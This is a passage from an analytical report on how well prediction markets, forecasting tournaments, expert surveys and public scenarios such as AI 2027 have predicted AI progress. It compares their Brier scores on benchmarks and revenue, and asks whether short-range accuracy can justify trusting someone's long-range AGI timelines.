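| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Above the experts' 95th percentile | 15% | 30% |
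| Above the superforecasters' 95th percentile | 25% | 50% |

If Metaculus was right, the tournament's experts and superforecasters were both overconfident, the superforecasters more so. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the experts, the superforecasters and finally Hypermind. The institute's later results confirmed that the experts had done better than the superforecasters on both benchmarks. Using Metaculus as a yardstick had therefore ranked the two groups correctly before their questions resolved, although the Metaculus forecasters had an extra year of news to draw on.

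Steinhardt's comparison also contains the only hint about how having money at stake affects experts' predictions of AI progress. In 2022, judging by his own surprise and informal conversations, he thought machine learning researchers would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters. A year later, the tournament's experts had done better than the generalists. Steinhardt suggests that the change came partly because people put more effort into formal forecasts with some money attached, and partly because of who chose to make them. This is a reasonable guess, but the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the money, because nobody had recorded the earlier opinions as probabilities and they came from different people at a different time.

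Inside information can affect tournaments as well as markets. In a comment on the 2023 results, someone who took part in both Hypermind's contest and the persuasion tournament said they had known GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public. They skipped the MMLU question, but a less scrupulous forecaster could have answered it and looked unusually skilled.

### A threshold AI had already crossed

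Forecasters can also be wrong about what AI can do now. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the dangers of large language models. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

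The median respondent thought AI wouldn't match such a team until after 2030. When the researchers checked, existing models had already done so. The result fits other scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark from the research groups SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the test. On questions matched to each expert's specialty, o3 beat 94% of the virologists.

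The median answer was therefore at least five years too late. The error was about the performance of current models, which a biologist may have no reason to follow. It also affects respondents' other answers. An expert who expected this ability after 2030 and thought it would greatly increase the risk of an epidemic should raise their estimate of the present risk on learning that it already exists.

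This is only one question about one benchmark, but it suggests a problem with comparing surveys and markets. If traders know the latest benchmark scores and survey respondents don't, the market can be more accurate even if the traders are no better at forecasting. As a precaution, a tester can give both groups the current scores before they answer.

### Metaculus's record on AI questions

Metaculus is the only one of the four main platforms with published scores for AI questions. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* covers 64 resolved yes-or-no questions (10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users) and 88 questions that asked for a number or date (13,683 forecasts from 1,114 users). On the yes-or-no questions, the community forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. A less favourable figure of 0.237 that circulated earlier was based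 on only some of the questions.

Scores from around the same time also show how accuracy changed with how far ahead the forecasts were made. The table lists the community forecast separately from Metaculus's own, which is calculated with a formula that gives more weight to people with better records.

| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community, AI | Formula, AI | Community, all subjects |
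|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 0.145 |

A year ahead, the community's forecasts on AI were no better than always answering 50%. Its forecasts on all subjects scored 0.145 at the same horizon, over 334 questions. The AI questions may have been harder, though, and there were only 13 of them, too few for a firm conclusion. Only one AI question had a forecast from three years ahead, so these figures are almost no help in judging forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

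The formula did much better than the community, which is consistent with the Good Judgment Project's finding that weighting people by past accuracy improves an aggregate. If Metaculus tuned the formula on some of the same questions, this comparison overstates its advantage. Either way, comparisons of experts with "Metaculus" need to specify which forecast they use, because the two differ by 0.147 at a one-year horizon, several times the gap between most of the groups compared in earlier experiments.

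A separate review by Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organisation, covers a Metaculus tournament of 111 questions on AI progress, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved clearly. The review used a logarithmic score, on which higher is better and a positive score beats chance. Forecasts made with Metaculus's formula averaged 0.701 when the questions closed, and about 70% of them beat chance. The average for all of Metaculus's numerical questions was 2.17, so the AI forecasts were useful but less informative than usual. Part of that gap may again reflect harder questions.

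*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, a review from July 2021, found weak and inconclusive evidence that Metaculus forecasters had expected AI progress to be faster than it was. The review had only 64 resolved questions, and its record was incomplete because others were resolved slowly. Someone who had written many of the site's AI questions planned to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but hadn't done so 18 months later. Including those questions could have changed the review's conclusion.

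Open Philanthropy found that the forecasts' bias towards faster or slower progress differed significantly between questions about benchmarks and questions about computing power or numbers of publications. Benchmark questions are the easiest AI questions to resolve, but a tester who uses only those could reach a different conclusion from one who includes other types.

### Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold

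People have traded on dozens of AI contracts on Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold, and many have resolved, but nobody has published scores for the AI contracts alone, along with the number of questions and how far ahead the forecasts were made. Claims that prediction markets forecast AI well therefore rely on the markets' record on other subjects.

Inferring a market's accuracy on AI from its accuracy on other subjects is risky, because accuracy differs between subjects even on the same exchange. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that the calibration of Kalshi's and Polymarket's prices depends on the type of event, the time left before resolution and the size of the trades. Political prices on both exchanges tend to be too close to 50%. Someone could correct for this by reading a political price of 70% as 75%. If AI prices are already too extreme, perhaps because enthusiasts do most of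 the trading, the same correction would make them less accurate.

Elections show what a proper comparison would look like. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) scored betting markets against the statistical models of The Economist and FiveThirtyEight, whose makers were not betting on the result. It used the same contests and the same days for both. These are the Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 1:

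| | 56 state and district contracts | 19 Senate races |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Kalshi | 0.041 | 0.090 |
| The Economist | 0.046 | 0.108 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.053 | 0.094 |

The markets did better than the models in both sets of contests, but this is weaker evidence than the number of contests might suggest, because contests held on the same day share national trends and polling errors. Throughout the presidential race, the markets gave Donald Trump a better chance than the models did, and he won. One national swing could have put the markets ahead in many states at once.

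No published study scores AI experts with nothing at stake against Metaculus, Manifold, Kalshi or Polymarket on the same resolved AI questions, with both sides forecasting at the same time. The persuasion tournament had matching questions but paid both groups, while Steinhardt had no recorded forecasts from unpaid researchers. A researcher could fill the gap fairly cheaply by asking AI experts for probabilities on contracts that are already open. Many contracts on AI models resolve within a year, but the results would provide little evidence about AGI.

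## How unstaked surveys and public predictions about AI have scored

Several forecasts about AI by forecasters with little or nothing at stake can now be checked against what happened. Most of these checks score the forecasts on their own questions, with no market or tournament forecast for comparison.

### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

The oldest scored set of predictions comes from the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016. AI researchers estimated how many years it would take for AI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do each of 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing Python code and winning the World Series of Poker. Levermore (2023) compared the median answers with what AI had done by February 2023.

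The survey defined a task as feasible when one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Outsiders can't observe what a lab could do, so Levermore compared the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey with the tasks that AI had publicly done within 6.5 years. He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, while the forecasts implied about nine. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21 (on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better).

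To get a probability for 5.5 years, Levermore rounded down to the nearest probability the researchers had given, and used 10% for anything lower. For example, they gave AI a 10% chance of writing good Python code within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, so he used 10%.

| Probability used | Tasks | Done by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The six tasks that AI did despite a forecast of 10% account for 0.15 of the 0.21. They include transcribing speech, writing Python code and answering open-ended questions. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. The total of ten tasks against nine looks accurate partly because these errors cancelled out.

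Levermore says the researchers did a fairly good job, but their forecasts were only slightly more accurate than a simple baseline. Giving every task the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22. The researchers did know something about which tasks would come first. When Levermore randomly swapped the forecasts between tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, though that was a single shuffle and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. But the researchers' forecasts varied between tasks by more than their knowledge justified, and this cancelled out most of the accuracy they gained from that knowledge.

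Levermore also tested whether the dates were systematically too early or too late. The score would have been 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times sooner, and 0.26 (according to his summary) or 0.27 (according to his main text) if every date had been 1.5 times later. This is weak evidence that the researchers had the overall pace about right, because much of the difference from the actual forecasts' score comes from rounding. Drawing straight lines between the researchers' three dates, instead of rounding, gives 0.22 for the actual forecasts, 0.25 for the sooner dates and 0.23 for the later ones. With only 32 tasks, gaps that small could easily be luck.

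The score depends even more on the rulings about which tasks AI had done. Levermore was 90% confident that the number was between 7 and 15. Reversing the ruling on any task with a 10% forecast changes the score by 0.025, so the score would be 0.34 if AI had done five more of those tasks and 0.14 if it had done three fewer. He ruled that AI could not yet write a high school essay that would get high marks, which was debatable three months after the release of ChatGPT.

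Later rounds of the survey may not have been as accurate. In 2022, for example, respondents predicted that some milestones were years away when AI had already reached them. They may not have known about the latest systems, or they may have set a higher standard for success than the people who judged the milestones met. Either way, their dates for those milestones are weak evidence of how well they can predict progress.

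The score of 0.21 also nearly matches the Metaculus community's 0.207 on AI questions, but the two groups answered different questions over different time horizons.

### Mathematics decades ahead of the survey

The December 2024 survey reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* contains a much larger error. The median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the rank of the Millennium Problems was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI solved one of the Millennium Problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, and helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

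The median was 28 years too late, but a 50% chance by 2054 includes some chance by 2026. If the chance were the same every year, 50% over 30 years would imply about 4.5% over the first two, for a Brier score of 0.91. Most respondents probably expected the chance to rise as AI improved, which would lower their implied probability for 2026 and make their score slightly worse.

The sample may have contributed to the error. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, then removed those from people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list. These researchers would have been the first to see what the newest models could do in mathematics.

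Still, other groups did little better. In August and September 2025, LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring panel, asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts and 58 superforecasters took part. The median expert gave 20% by 2030 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025) and 60% by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. If the chance were the same every year, 20% by 2030 would imply about 5% by the end of 2026.

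The LEAP panel's forecast is similar to the AI Impacts figure, even though LEAP's question was easier to satisfy because it counted substantial assistance. In summer 2026, superforecasters gave a 5% chance for the rest of the year, which is a higher rate per month, but they had seen up to a year more of AI progress than the LEAP panel. Todd, a LEAP panelist, had given 7% by the end of 2027. With only one event and such similar forecasts, the scores can't show which group forecasts better, but they do show that the surveyed researchers weren't unusual in missing the event.

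### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began asking people to forecast AI progress in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the 421 participants came mostly from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far sooner than the AI Impacts respondents did.

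The survey also ranked its participants. The researcher Ajeya Cotra came third, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford came 14th. A ranked score is a small stake, so this survey falls between the AI Impacts surveys and a tournament in how much participants have at stake.

| Question | Value shown to participants | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
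| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

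On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts. The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. But OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24%. People who answered before the announcement had to foresee a rise of about 39 percentage points, and those who answered after it only about 17, so a fair score would separate the two groups.

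The RE-Bench result is also uncertain. It comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks a newer model from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher.

The participants' forecasts for Cybench were much too low. Some expected slow progress because its tasks were difficult, and didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because such scores would attract scrutiny. The second group may have been right about AI's abilities and wrong about what companies would report, but a forecasting score doesn't separate these two kinds of error.

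The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the starting figure of $4.7 billion included an OpenAI number from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median participant expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $21.8 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated starting figure therefore explains about two-fifths of the error, and the rest comes from underestimating growth.

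Participants expected public concern about AI to rise much more than it did. Those with the highest forecasts thought job losses and safety worries would attract far more attention. People who follow AI closely may overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. Participants gave a 60% chance that the rating would rise for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, couldn't be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. The score covers only three questions, and OpenAI decided the outcome of all of them.

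### LEAP's payment and early results

It is unclear whether LEAP's panelists are rewarded for accuracy. The institute's accounts of its rounds mention no such reward, but its researchers have defended asking panelists what the panel itself will later conclude, on the grounds that this lets them attach incentives to questions that would otherwise be hard to resolve. That suggests they reward accuracy on at least some questions. LEAP's results are therefore weaker evidence about unstaked forecasts than those of the AI Impacts surveys, whose respondents had nothing to gain from being right.

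The panelists also put in more effort than people usually do in a survey. Murphy and colleagues report that the 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy specialists. In the first three rounds, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote explanations averaging 92 words, which were shorter than the superforecasters' explanations.

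AI has nevertheless already passed or nearly reached several of the experts' median forecasts:

| Benchmark | Median expert forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 | 94% in September 2026 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |

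Todd gives the results for the first two. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems, and the round that asked about it closed on 20 December 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards, the level the median expert had forecast for five years later. Superforecasters disagreed about this benchmark, and a quarter of them expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

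The error on LiveCodeBench Pro may be smaller than it looks. A reader commented on the institute's post that the hard set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. If the 15 problems are a random sample, five successes are consistent with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. The problems also change over time, and the institute resolves the question by the best score on any set, so a lucky score on one set can raise the outcome even if scores on the others are lower.

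FrontierMath is stronger evidence that the panel expected progress to be too slow. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030, and AI passed that level in 2026. Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which he says was higher than most panelists' forecasts. The AI Digest participants correctly expected 40% by the end of 2025, even though they answered several months before the LEAP panel and had less news to draw on. Their advantage probably came from their greater optimism about AI, since many of them were junior and LEAP's experts were chosen for their prominence.

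Panelists can also be misled by the background information they receive. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, when the true figure was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues explain that the panel saw a starting value of 2%, from an early version of a study that later put the figure at 4.1% for November 2024. A forecaster who answered 4% therefore expected that share to double. If the 5.7% was measured in the same way as the revised figure, the share grew by only about 40%, so the forecaster overestimated growth and still gave a number that was too low.

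### Todd's tally

Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. For instance, the superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

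He included five forecasts he made for LEAP. He counts three as within the range he gave and two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, as much too slow. In early 2025 he wasn't sure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also says he hadn't realized that, on a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as 10% to 20%.

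Todd's choice of questions favours the conclusion that people underestimated AI progress. Most concern benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, where AI did unusually well. He mentions that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, but a correct forecast of no change attracts less attention than a missed breakthrough. Several of his questions also run to the end of 2026 or later, so by October a forecast could already have proved too low but not too high (the early-resolution bias again). His own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may yet prove too high.

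Experts also predicted AI benchmark results better than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, but ranking them above superforecasters may already be out of date. In LEAP's spring 2026 round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. The two groups had also moved closer on how much AI will matter by 2040, rated on a ten-level scale of technological importance. The experts' average was 0.36 levels above the superforecasters' in summer 2025 and 0.17 levels above it nine months later. A tester who shortens superforecasters' current timelines because their earlier ones were too long could be correcting an error they no longer make.

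Company leaders are the hardest group to score. LEAP's panelists gave numerical answers to fixed questions, whereas leaders choose what to predict, when to predict it and how precisely to word it. Todd's rule of thumb is that things leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. That is a delay of at most a year, but the rule doesn't cover how to correct longer predictions. If a leader said in 2025 that AGI was two years away, adding a year gives 2028, while tripling the wait gives 2031.

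Todd says that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the progress in mathematics, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed as fantasy. One correct forecast doesn't show how often Schmidt's other forecasts have been right.

### AI 2027 graded by its authors

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is easier to check than most public predictions because it gives many dates and figures. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own work by comparing how quickly each measure had moved with the pace predicted in the scenario. A score of 100% means that progress matched the predicted pace, and 50% means that it was half as fast.

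Overall, they put progress on the quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75% after more data arrived. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

The individual results varied:

- The scenario predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best score was 74.5%.
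- OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.
- METR's time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in the model behind the scenario, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph the authors originally published, which contained an error.

The overall figure depends on how one combines these results. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, which gave between 58% and 66%. Taking all the predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider that a worse measure. They also decided which predictions were precise enough to grade numerically, and judged most of the others to be on pace. Authors who grade themselves can unintentionally favour themselves in such choices, but Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the lower average.

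The pace measure isn't a proper scoring rule, because the scenario describes one course of events without giving its probability. Todd notes that the scenario represented the authors' most likely outcome, which came earlier than their median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in each of the next three years, and 35% later. Their most likely year is 2027, but their median is 2029. If AGI arrives in 2029, a grader who looks only at their most likely year will call the forecast two years too early, although the median was right.

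Later evidence changed some of the grades. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI's speed-up of AI research lagged the scenario. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that this would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. But METR's estimate is rough and applies to a single company. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times.

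### Benchmarks and real work

Most of these records measure progress by benchmarks, which may exaggerate how useful AI is at work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared METR's time horizon with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their staff gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmark scores predicted task lengths 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google, and the AI 2027 scenario implied tasks more than 100 times longer.

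Much of the gap exists because the numbers measure different things. METR times its tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer would need, but a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full factor of ten still leaves gaps of 3.3 and 4.1 times. Naam also raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the tools the AI used, so the figure depends on his estimate of how common those problems were.

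Naam's strongest evidence is that the length of task AI could complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If AI's performance on real tasks were 100 times lower than the benchmark figure but doubled as often, it would be only about seven doublings behind. But if the slower growth continued, benchmark trends would give dates for automating AI research that are much too early.

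Todd and Naam can both be right because they are scoring forecasts of different things. The LEAP panelists forecast METR's benchmark result, so OpenAI's internal data doesn't affect how accurate that forecast was. By Naam's figures, someone who predicted that AI would do several hours of a researcher's ordinary work unaided by late 2026 was too optimistic, even if they got the benchmark right. Revenue also measures real use, and forecasts of it were mostly too low.

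### How much a stake would have helped

These records can't show how much accuracy the forecasters lost by having no stake, because few of the questions also had a staked forecast made at the same time. In 2023, Levermore called for detailed forecasts of the same AI developments from experts, pundits and professional forecasters. His own comparison used altered versions of the experts' answers because he had no forecasts from another group.

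The main error in unstaked forecasts was to expect slower progress on benchmarks and mathematics than occurred, and the available evidence gives little reason to blame the lack of a stake. Forecasters with money at stake made the same error on MATH and MMLU in 2021 and 2022, and LEAP's panelists made it after spending most of an hour on each survey. The unstaked researchers of 2016 got the overall number of milestones about right, so a tester can't correct every unstaked forecast by moving its dates earlier.

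A stake could plausibly have reduced the smaller errors that came from old information. Someone betting on AI revenue would have had a reason to check whether $4.7 billion was still current, and a trader betting on AI-assisted work would have looked for the latest version of the study. For the Millennium Problems, forecasters had no figure to look up and had to judge whether AI that could solve hard problems with known answers would soon solve ones that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Todd says he expected a larger gap between those two abilities.

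For company leaders, the larger benefit of a stake might be precision. A market contract or tournament question must specify an event and a deadline, and participants must commit to a price or a probability. A leader who says that AGI is "a few years away" specifies none of these, so even a complete collection of such statements could not be given a Brier score.

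## Using short-range accuracy to judge long-range timelines

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2031 or in 2060, but many people who make such forecasts also predict things that resolve within a year. The transfer test uses their scores on the nearer questions to decide whose AGI dates to trust. It rests on three premises:

1. Accuracy is a stable skill, so people who forecast well this year tend to forecast well next year.
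2. The skill carries over from one subject to another, such as from elections to AI.
3. The skill carries over from questions that resolve in months to questions that resolve in decades.

A forecaster's advantage can shrink from one season to the next, with a change of subject, and over a longer horizon, and these reductions compound. In the Good Judgment Project, ordinary forecasters' poll scores in one season had a correlation of 0.38 with their scores in the next. Suppose, for illustration, that the change of subject halves the remaining advantage and the longer horizon halves it again. Someone two standard deviations above average in one season, at about the 98th percentile, would then have an expected advantage on AGI of 2 × 0.38 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.19 standard deviations. That is around the 58th percentile, so their AGI date would deserve only a little more weight than anyone else's.

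### Whether accuracy persists

The best evidence that forecasting skill is stable comes from the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts how they picked the top 2% of their volunteers and put them in teams together. If these superforecasters had only been lucky, their later scores should have fallen back towards the average.

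*False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) gives rough figures for the difference in skill, based on a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues. To catch 84% of the events that happened, superforecasters had to accept false alarms on 50% of the events that didn't, compared with 67% for ordinary forecasters. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the project's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, including a prediction market for intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

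Individual skill explains only part of that margin, because the project also trained its forecasters, put the best of them in teams and combined their answers well. Still, skill at short-range geopolitical questions seems to last for years.

### From one subject to another

The evidence that forecasting skill carries over between subjects is mixed. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* cites a supporting case, in which superforecasters did better than academics at predicting ranges for the effects of development programmes several years ahead. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, warns that superforecasting ability in one field does not necessarily transfer to others. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, superforecasters assigned lower probabilities than the experts did to the AI results that occurred.

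Skill may not even carry over between two questions about AI. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, participants could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Epoch AI reports that an average of 81% of these ranges contained the result across the five benchmarks, but only 58% did for AI companies' revenue. Someone who had tested these people on benchmarks alone would have trusted their revenue ranges too much. But there was only one revenue question, and a single surprise can put the result outside most people's ranges.

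Tetlock, Lu and Mellers also point out that, as of 2022, nobody had tested whether superforecasters' methods work for rare, extreme events. The tournament's organisers chose questions they thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of a "yes" answer, because very easy and very hard questions don't separate good forecasters from bad ones. A forecaster's record on ordinary questions therefore gives little reason to trust their estimate that AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction rather than 0.1% or 10%.

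### From months to decades

Few long-range forecasts have been precise enough to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that past studies were hard to learn from, partly for this reason, and a new study the organisation commissioned had some of the same problems.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, had better data. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked small groups of specialists and well-educated generalists to estimate the chance that various countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. By 2022, all these forecasts could be scored. The table gives Brier scores averaged over the three horizons, on a 0-to-1 scale where lower is better.

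| | Specialists in the subject | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The nuclear specialists were ahead at five years (0.02 against 0.03) and kept a significant lead over the full set of horizons. Their score worsened only to 0.05 at 25 years. On borders, specialists had no significant advantage, and errors grew about 2.5 times as fast with each year of horizon. This fits the premise that people who are ahead early stay ahead, but it compares groups on two subjects, so it doesn't show that the most accurate individuals at five years were also the most accurate at 25.

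The nuclear result also rests on very few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. The two groups included just 15 nuclear specialists, who spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. AI changes much faster, so the accuracy of AI forecasts may decline faster too.

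The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| By | Nuclear specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5% | 13% |
| 2022 | 11% | 18% |
| 2047 | 29% | 30% |
| 2097 | 40% | 42% |

The specialists have the better record so far because nobody has used a nuclear weapon since the forecasts were made. That record doesn't help anyone choose between the two groups' forecasts for 2047 and 2097, which are nearly the same. A nuclear war before 2007 would also have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists a worse score (0.85) than the others (0.73).

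### Short-range scores and beliefs about AI

AI has the opposite problem. People who disagree about the distant future often make similar forecasts for the near future, so their short-range scores are also similar. The transfer test can then fail even if all three premises hold.

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants in its 2022 persuasion tournament into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions, then compared the groups' estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The most accurate forecasters were not systematically more or less worried than the others.

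This rules out a strong link but not a weak one. The tournament began with 169 people and lost about a third of them, so each correlation has a standard error of between 0.08 and 0.10, and a true correlation of 0.15 could easily look like zero. Luck in the short-range scores would also hide part of any real link. Not all of the 38 questions were about AI. On the AI questions, the experts were more accurate, and they were also more worried about AI in the long run, though the outcomes of those questions may reflect little more than one surprise.

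Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found a likely reason why short-range accuracy was not linked to long-range forecasts. The participants most concerned about AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run, but not for the short run. If worried and unworried people give an AI benchmark the same probability, they get the same score on it whatever happens.

The AI Digest survey gives a similar result for timelines. Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the five benchmarks, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059, where higher is better. The gap is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

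Participants who expected HLMI earlier tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, for instance on FrontierMath. But some results were above the median forecast and others below it, so higher forecasts were more accurate on some benchmarks and less accurate on others. The survey also included few people with very long timelines, since 90% of participants expected HLMI by 2040, so it can't show how accurate someone who expects HLMI in 2070 would have been.

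### Agreeing on benchmarks, disagreeing on AGI

Epoch AI illustrates the disagreement with two forecasters. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, had a median AGI date of around 2031 when the two compared their views. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI, so Erdil's later date doesn't require slower progress on benchmarks.

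An AGI date depends on estimates of how fast benchmark scores will rise and how much work will remain once they are high. Suppose two people both expect AI to reach 95% on a set of software tasks in 2027. One thinks such an AI will need four more years of development to replace human researchers, which gives 2031. The other thinks the tasks leave out most of what makes real jobs hard, and that the rest will take 33 years, which gives 2060. If AI does reach 95% in 2027, both will have been right about the benchmark, but their AGI dates will still be 29 years apart.

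More information may not settle disputes about AI timelines. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They name several sources of disagreement, including whether current methods can scale up to AGI and how quickly AI will speed up its own development. A year of benchmark results is only indirect evidence on either question.

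Measures of real use should be more informative, but the evidence from them so far is mixed. Ramez Naam's data on tasks at OpenAI and Google favour a view like Erdil's, while the fast growth of AI companies' revenue is evidence against it.

### How far one result should move opinion

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. If someone compares a short-timeline view with a long-timeline view, then

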